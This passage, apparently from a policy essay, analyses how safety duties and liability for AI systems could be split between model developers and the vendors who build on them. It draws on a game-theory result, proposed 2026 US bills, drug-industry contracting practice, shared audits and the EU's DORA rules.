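Without a rule, if the developer did no safety work, the vendor would raise safety only to 0.25. Both would earn less, so the developer invests in safety. If a rule requires the vendor to reach 0.40, the developer can leave all the safety work to the vendor. The product sells for a little less, but the developer saves more than it loses. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, even though the vendor obeys the rule.

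In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the vendor alone has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the one-number version there is always some weak rule on the vendor that backfires, as long as each firm gets part of the revenue. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which the firms chose performance as well as safety, and found rules that backfired there too.

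Suitable minimum investments for both firms work better, and can even raise both firms' profits. Each would gain if both invested more, but the vendor invests last and would be tempted to cut its contribution after the developer had paid for its own. A rule that binds both firms prevents this, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

In the table, a strict minimum for the vendor alone makes the product as safe as minimums for both would, although it leaves the vendor with no profit. The theorem therefore doesn't show that rules on vendors generally reduce safety. It also uses no data about actual firms, so it isn't evidence that any real law has reduced safety. It assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum, and that the vendor can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A vendor that can't retrain the model may be unable to do that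 for slurred speech.

The basic model also has only one vendor. A developer with thousands of customers would be unlikely to stop its safety work because one country had set a weak standard for ambulance software. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three vendors in different fields, in which a rule on the vendors lowers safety in two of those fields, but all three vendors face the same rule. The result is therefore most relevant to a weak standard that covers most of a developer's market. The patient isn't a player in the model, so harm counts only insofar as it affects what customers pay.

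### Who wants the duty where

Several American proposals from 2026 would put more responsibility on developers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The stroke patient's family would be one such third party. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Law360) reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day.

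Other senators have discussed a "duty of care" for developers. Under the plan that Reuters described in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Like the fines that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favor, this would let the government act before an accident. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Depending on the wording, it could eliminate Colorado's duties for deployers as well as those for developers.

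A bipartisan House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from regulating model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Like California's SB 53, it would probably do little for an ambulance vendor.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Supporters argue that liability would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

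Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) said Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Two weeks later, Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Embracing liability leaves open which company should pay.

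Others would leave more of the responsibility with the organizations that use AI. During the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on large models that the governor vetoed in 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison works for uses a developer can't foresee, but motor makers are still responsible for defects in the motor itself, such as one that causes a fire.

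Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the developers' tools to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documentation that includes known failures, and the professionals would remain responsible for their own work. The bill would reward disclosure, but doctors would have to make up for flaws that only the developer can remove.

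Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped fund, propose that the regulated organization using the AI should remain primarily responsible. Its suppliers would also have duties, based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Teichmann assigns duties by stage, giving transparency and safety duties to those who train general-purpose models, and risk management and oversight to those who adapt or deploy them.

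The argument for leaving the matter to contract comes from the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining cost nothing and everyone had perfect information, the firms would move each duty to whoever could perform it best, whichever firm the law had first assigned it to. Calabresi and Melamed accept the logic but compare the assumption to a physicist's assumption of no friction. In AI, the obstacles to bargaining are considerable. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a product built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another, so a vendor's threat to switch may not be credible. The patient doesn't take part in the bargaining, and a duty is worth little if the firm holding it can't pay. Still, a contract can specify the exact test to run and the person to phone, which no statute will do for every product.

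### Three cases

The principles and proposals are easier to compare on particular failures of the ambulance software.

| | Defect common to all users | Use the developer forbade | Harm only from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the hazard | Developer | Vendor | Developer and vendor, each in part |
| Who knows of it | Developer, if it runs the test | Vendor, and perhaps the developer | Nobody beforehand |
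| Who can prevent it most cheaply | Developer, if it has enough customers | Vendor | Vendor, if it gets notice of changes |
| Who can pay | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Some defects affect all users, as when the developer's model misreads slurred speech in every product built on it. Under all four principles the developer should hold the duty here, so this case is the strongest argument for proposals like Trahan's. Leaving the duty to contracts works badly, because hundreds of vendors would each pay for a filter or wait for someone else to fund the fix. A liability shield like Lummis's would help only if the developer had found the flaw and published it, and even then each user would have to work around it.

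**A use the developer forbade.** The developer's terms prohibit using its model to rank emergency calls, but the vendor uses it for that anyway. The vendor knew about the ban and could have avoided the harm simply by choosing another model. The developer's ability to pay is the only reason to hold it responsible. If it had to pay for every forbidden use, it would have little reason to write honest restrictions, since they wouldn't protect it. Ng's emphasis on applications fits this case well, and so does assigning the duty by contract, because the developer's terms already contain the ban.

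A developer that knows about a forbidden use, however, should have a duty to act. If it sees thousands of requests about chest pain from an ambulance company, it can cut off access or ask questions, probably at less cost than anyone else once the product is in use. Requiring it to read every customer's requests in search of forbidden uses would cost much more and conflict with the privacy terms that a medical vendor should want.

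**Some harm arises only when the model and the vendor's program are combined.** A new version of the model explains its reasoning before it gives a priority, but the vendor's program takes the first number it finds. When the explanation mentions that a patient's symptoms began four hours ago, the program assigns priority 4 instead of priority 1. The developer would find nothing wrong if it tested the model alone.

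This is a case of joint care, because the vendor's test depends on the developer's notice. Holding both firms liable, as Hawley and Murphy propose for hacking, gives each a reason to look for the problem, though each may rely on the other to do so. Reed and colleagues' approach would start with the ambulance service, which can't test the combination itself but can refuse to buy software from a vendor that doesn't test it.

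Separate duties suit the case better. The developer should give notice and early access, and the vendor should run a full test. Some combinations will still fail in ways that neither duty covers. The vendor chose the parts and put them together, so it should answer for those failures, much as a trial sponsor keeps any obligation it hasn't transferred. But the vendor may be the firm least able to pay, so it will need insurance for that duty to be worth anything.

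## Whether drug-industry agreements can work for AI

Drug companies and their contractors already divide duties in writing, so AI firms might be able to copy their agreements. The argument for doing so rests on four premises:

- The parties can name one firm that is finally responsible for the product.
- They can specify the contractor's work in advance.
- The buyer can audit the contractor.
- A regulator can inspect both firms and keep an unsafe product off the market.

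All four conditions broadly hold for drugs, although Emergent's vaccine plant shows that much can still go wrong. For AI, naming a responsible firm is easy. Specifying the work is harder but often possible, while audits and inspectors are mostly missing.

### Naming a responsible firm and specifying its work

The AI Act will make the ambulance vendor the provider of the ranking software, regardless of its contracts. But a responsible firm also has to be able to reject bad work from its suppliers. A drug owner can reject a batch of tablets and order another, whereas the vendor usually can't keep the old model for long after rejecting a new version.

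A contract for tablets can require each one to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. A laboratory tests a few and can reasonably assume that the rest of the batch is similar. Emergency calls vary far more than tablets, so a model that ranks a thousand test calls well may still fail on a dialect that none of the callers spoke. A contract for the model can set a pass mark on an agreed set of calls, which is useful but weaker than a drug specification. Other duties don't depend on the model's answers, so the parties can specify exactly how much notice the vendor gives, how long the host keeps its logs and who answers the phone at night.

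Dividing responsibility by cause is harder. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when connected, with AI components, which mix more like a blended soup. A drug factory can test its lactose before mixing it into a tablet. If the vendor fine-tunes the developer's model and the resulting model misranks a stroke call, it may be impossible to separate the developer's part of the error from the vendor's. They can run the same call through the original model, but a correct answer wouldn't prove that the fine-tuning alone was at fault. A clause that makes the developer liable for "faults in the base model" is therefore likely to lead to long disputes. It is safer to assign duties by action, requiring whoever changes a component to announce the change.

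A contract factory also knows which drug it is making, whereas a developer trains a general-purpose model before most of its uses exist. The developer's choices still affect those uses. Hopkins and colleagues found that when a base model met certain definitions of fairness, this changed the trade-offs between fairness and performance in models adapted from it, even if the adapting firm used another definition. A developer that has never considered emergency calls can't sensibly promise that its model will rank stroke calls correctly, but it can promise to disclose what it tested. The vendor then has to test the model for its own purpose.

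AI agents are the hardest systems to cover in a written specification. A drug manufacturer approves its suppliers before their ingredients enter the factory, but an agent may pick a service while it is running. Schnurr describes a financial adviser built from separate agents that analyze data, analyze trades, execute trades and evaluate risk. He points out that such a combination may behave in ways its individual models do not.

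The drug-industry model still works if the vendor limits its agent to approved services. An agent that dispatches ambulances could work within that limit, but one built to search the web could not, so its vendor would have to rely on testing instead.

### When the buyer is the weaker party

A large drug company can usually give its next trial or production run to another contractor, so contractors find it hard to refuse its audit requests. Drug companies don't always have this leverage. Emergent turned away J&J's quality staff when vaccine factories were scarce, and TeGenero was far smaller than Parexel, the firm it hired to run its trial.

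In AI, the buyer is normally the weaker party. Cen and colleagues found 1,204 companies with established ties involving AI models, but the ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. Concentration across the whole network has generally risen even as more companies have joined. The researchers expect that market shares based on revenue would look even more concentrated.

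This reversal changes the effect of the drug industry's rules. A trial sponsor keeps any duty its contract omits, so it has a reason to write a fuller contract, and it usually has the power to get one signed. A small AI vendor may see a gap in its contract but be unable to close it, because the developer offers everybody the same terms. The rule then determines who bears the loss, but the missing work still doesn't get done. Pressure from a regulator can fail for the same reason. A drug owner that fears a warning letter can demand repairs from its factory, but a small vendor has little leverage over a developer that would barely notice losing it.

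The vendor can buy from a smaller developer that wants the business, or run an openly published model on its own computers. In the second case, nobody else could change or retire the model, which solves most of the notification problem. But the vendor would have to maintain the system itself, and the model may be weaker than the best commercial ones. The ambulance service can refuse to buy the software, as long as it can still manage without it.

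Drug companies have faced a version of this problem with excipients, the inactive ingredients in a medicine, such as lactose and starch. Many excipient makers sell mainly to food companies, so a drug company may be a minor customer that is unlikely to get special terms. The industry has responded by sharing audits. Rx-360, a consortium founded in 2009, organizes joint audits of suppliers. Under the EXCiPACT certification scheme, one independent audit can serve many customers. Each drug company must still decide whether the ingredient suits its own product.

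### One audit for many customers

A developer with thousands of customers has an even better reason to prefer a shared audit. If 5,000 businesses each asked for an audit that took five days of the developer's staff time, the total would be 25,000 working days, more than a hundred people's work for a year. One shared audit could be a hundred times as thorough and take 500 days.

Schnurr similarly worries that too many requests for information are expensive to answer and can delay answers to the important ones. He suggests that suppliers publish general information once and keep private exchanges for matters that are sensitive or specific to a customer. But suppliers have to announce changes unprompted, because customers can't ask about changes they don't know of.

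Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, and other European financial firms set up the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017 to audit cloud companies jointly. The group has since audited Google's and Amazon's cloud services. The EU's financial-technology rules now expressly allow pooled audits and testing, "without prejudice to the ultimate responsibility of the financial entity" (Springlex, *Article 8 Contractual clauses*). A bank can share an auditor with its competitors but remains responsible for its own use of the service.

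AI developers already undergo one kind of shared check. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. Any customer can rely on the certificate, but it covers the company's procedures, not how a particular model handles emergency calls. METR's planned access to Anthropic is more extensive, and anyone will be able to read the risk assessments METR publishes, but these are unlikely to cover ambulance software.

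A shared audit would help the vendor most by checking whether the developer gives the notice it promises, keeps its records and follows up reports of harm. The vendor would still have to test the rankings itself. A mistake in a shared audit would also mislead every customer. The developer will often pay the auditor, so customers should at least have a say in choosing the auditor.

### Frameworks from industry bodies

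Cloud companies have long published charts that divide security tasks between themselves and their customers. Amazon calls its own part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud. Microsoft has extended the idea to AI, with separate layers for the platform, the application and how people use it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a more detailed version in July 2025. Its AI Controls Matrix lists 243 control objectives and indicates which belong to cloud hosts, model developers, application vendors and others in the chain.

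A chart like this gives a small vendor a starting point that a large supplier may already accept. But it isn't binding until a contract includes it, and there seem to be no public figures on how many AI contracts do.

The cloud charts have a longer record. In 2019, an intruder exploited a misconfigured firewall to take data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a bank that stored the data with Amazon. Amazon said the error was in a part of the system that the bank had configured. The next year, an American banking regulator fined Capital One $80 million and did not fine Amazon. The division of tasks may well have been fair, since the bank controlled the firewall, but a supplier that drafts the chart is unlikely to assign itself a task it would rather avoid.

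### What public buyers have obtained

Governments can write their own standard terms. In 2023, with the European Commission's support, a network of public buyers published model clauses for buying AI, which it updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for others. The clauses cover subjects such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and audits. They leave payment and liability to the main contract, much as a quality agreement does. An ambulance service could attach the high-risk version to its contract today, well before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply.

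The clauses are voluntary, though, and bind only the supplier that signs them. The vendor could promise the service an audit that covers the model and then find that the developer won't allow one. No published study appears to show how many buyers use the clauses or whether suppliers behave differently because of them.

The United States government, a much larger customer, sought more ambitious terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates standing contracts that other federal agencies buy from, drafted a clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in the work, and GSA could have added it to existing contracts as well as new ones, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). It also covered change management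 and performance, and would have taken precedence over sellers' own commercial terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

Industry objected strongly. GSA published the draft on March 6, 2026, and by March 26 it had postponed the clause and extended the comment period, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The revised version of June 17 is narrower, covering safeguards for data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and caps contractors' liability for decommissioning. The government would also have to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending a contract for cause. On July 20, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*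 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) still described the clause as a proposal.

Some of these changes are sensible, since a contractor should normally get a chance to correct a mistake. But if the US government softened its terms before anyone had signed them, an ambulance service negotiating alone should not expect to get stricter ones.

### Finance's version of the drug model

The EU has come closest to the drug model in finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, prescribes terms for financial firms' technology contracts and puts some of their suppliers under direct supervision.

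DORA requires a contract in which each side's rights and obligations are "clearly allocated and set out in writing" (Springlex, *Article 30 Key contractual provisions*). If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank, an auditor it appoints and the regulator must have "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The parties can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. The supplier must also help with incidents, free or at a price set beforehand, and report developments that could seriously affect its service.

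These rules strengthen a bank's bargaining position, because it can tell a supplier that it cannot legally sign without the required terms. Small banks get the same minimum terms as large ones. A supplier that dislikes the terms can still refuse, but few would want to lose a whole industry's business. Nearly nine in ten significant euro-area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Ambulance services alone are a far smaller market, so a similar law would probably have to cover health and emergency services together.

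DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology suppliers as critical. The authorities identified these suppliers by collecting financial firms' registers of technology contracts, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. Together, the registers show how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single bank could work out.

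In November 2025, the authorities named 19 companies for supervision under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported that regulators at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026 signaled that DORA could eventually reach specialist AI companies. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) adds that Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, perhaps because supervision would reassure banks. There is no timetable, so for now, when a bank uses Claude through Amazon, the authorities supervise Amazon but not Anthropic, which develops Claude.

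Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the authority in charge of a supplier can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations on matters such as updates, contract terms and subcontractors. A supplier that refuses documents or inspections faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or a maximum of about 0.5% of a year's turnover. It faces no such penalty for ignoring a recommendation, but national regulators can order financial firms to stop using the service as a last resort.

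EU inspectors have less power abroad, where they can visit a supplier's premises only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. EU financial firms can use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, but an AI developer's engineers and test records might all stay in California. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. The FDA has more power over foreign drug factories because it can keep a factory's products out of the United States if the factory refuses an inspection.

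It is too early to tell whether DORA makes banks safer. The first annual report on incidents attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). This is a good reason to supervise suppliers, but we can't tell whether supervision works without a comparable figure from before the law.

### What needs a statute or an inspector

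Outside finance, no AI regulator has the full powers of a drug inspectorate. The EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers that don't comply. But developers can release a model without prior approval, whereas a company needs FDA approval before it sells a new drug. The vendor of emergency-call software will normally carry out its own conformity assessment. The United States has no general inspectorate for AI models, although the FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device.

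| Part of the drug model | What a contract can do | What it can't do without a statute or an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| A written list of tasks, records and contacts | Nearly everything | Make an unwilling supplier sign |
| Notice of changes | Bind a direct supplier that agrees | Guarantee a minimum period for small customers |
| Audits | Give access to strong buyers, or to groups of buyers | Give weak buyers access |
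| Responsibility that a firm keeps after outsourcing | Settle which firm pays the other | Make the firm answer to a regulator |
| A supplier's duty to stop unsafe work | Let the customer claim for a breach | Apply even if the customer wants the work to continue |
| Finding a fault that affects many customers | Arrange for customers to pool reports | Search the records of firms that refuse to share them |
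| Keeping an unsafe product off the market | Let each customer stop using it | Stop everyone from using it |

A few lines of legislation would create most of the missing rights. A statute could require developers to give every business customer minimum notice and access to an independent audit. Developers would probably accept this more readily than a separate audit for each customer, which would cost them far more.

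A lighter alternative is to let firms write their own terms but make the most unfair ones unenforceable. The EU's Data Act does this for data-sharing contracts between businesses, to prevent "the exploitation of contractual imbalances" (according to its introduction on EUR-Lex). A similar rule for AI could strike out a term that let a developer hide a known safety failure from its customers. But a small vendor might have to sue its main supplier to benefit from such a rule, so prescribed terms would be better for the most important duties.

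Inspectors cost more than agreements or a statute, but a statute without inspectors can leave many violations undiscovered. Semler's clients had good reason to want honest results, yet it took FDA inspectors to find the swapped samples. An AI inspectorate could start with the few developers whose models many essential services share. It would first have to find out which services use those models, and nobody outside finance keeps registers like the ones DORA requires.
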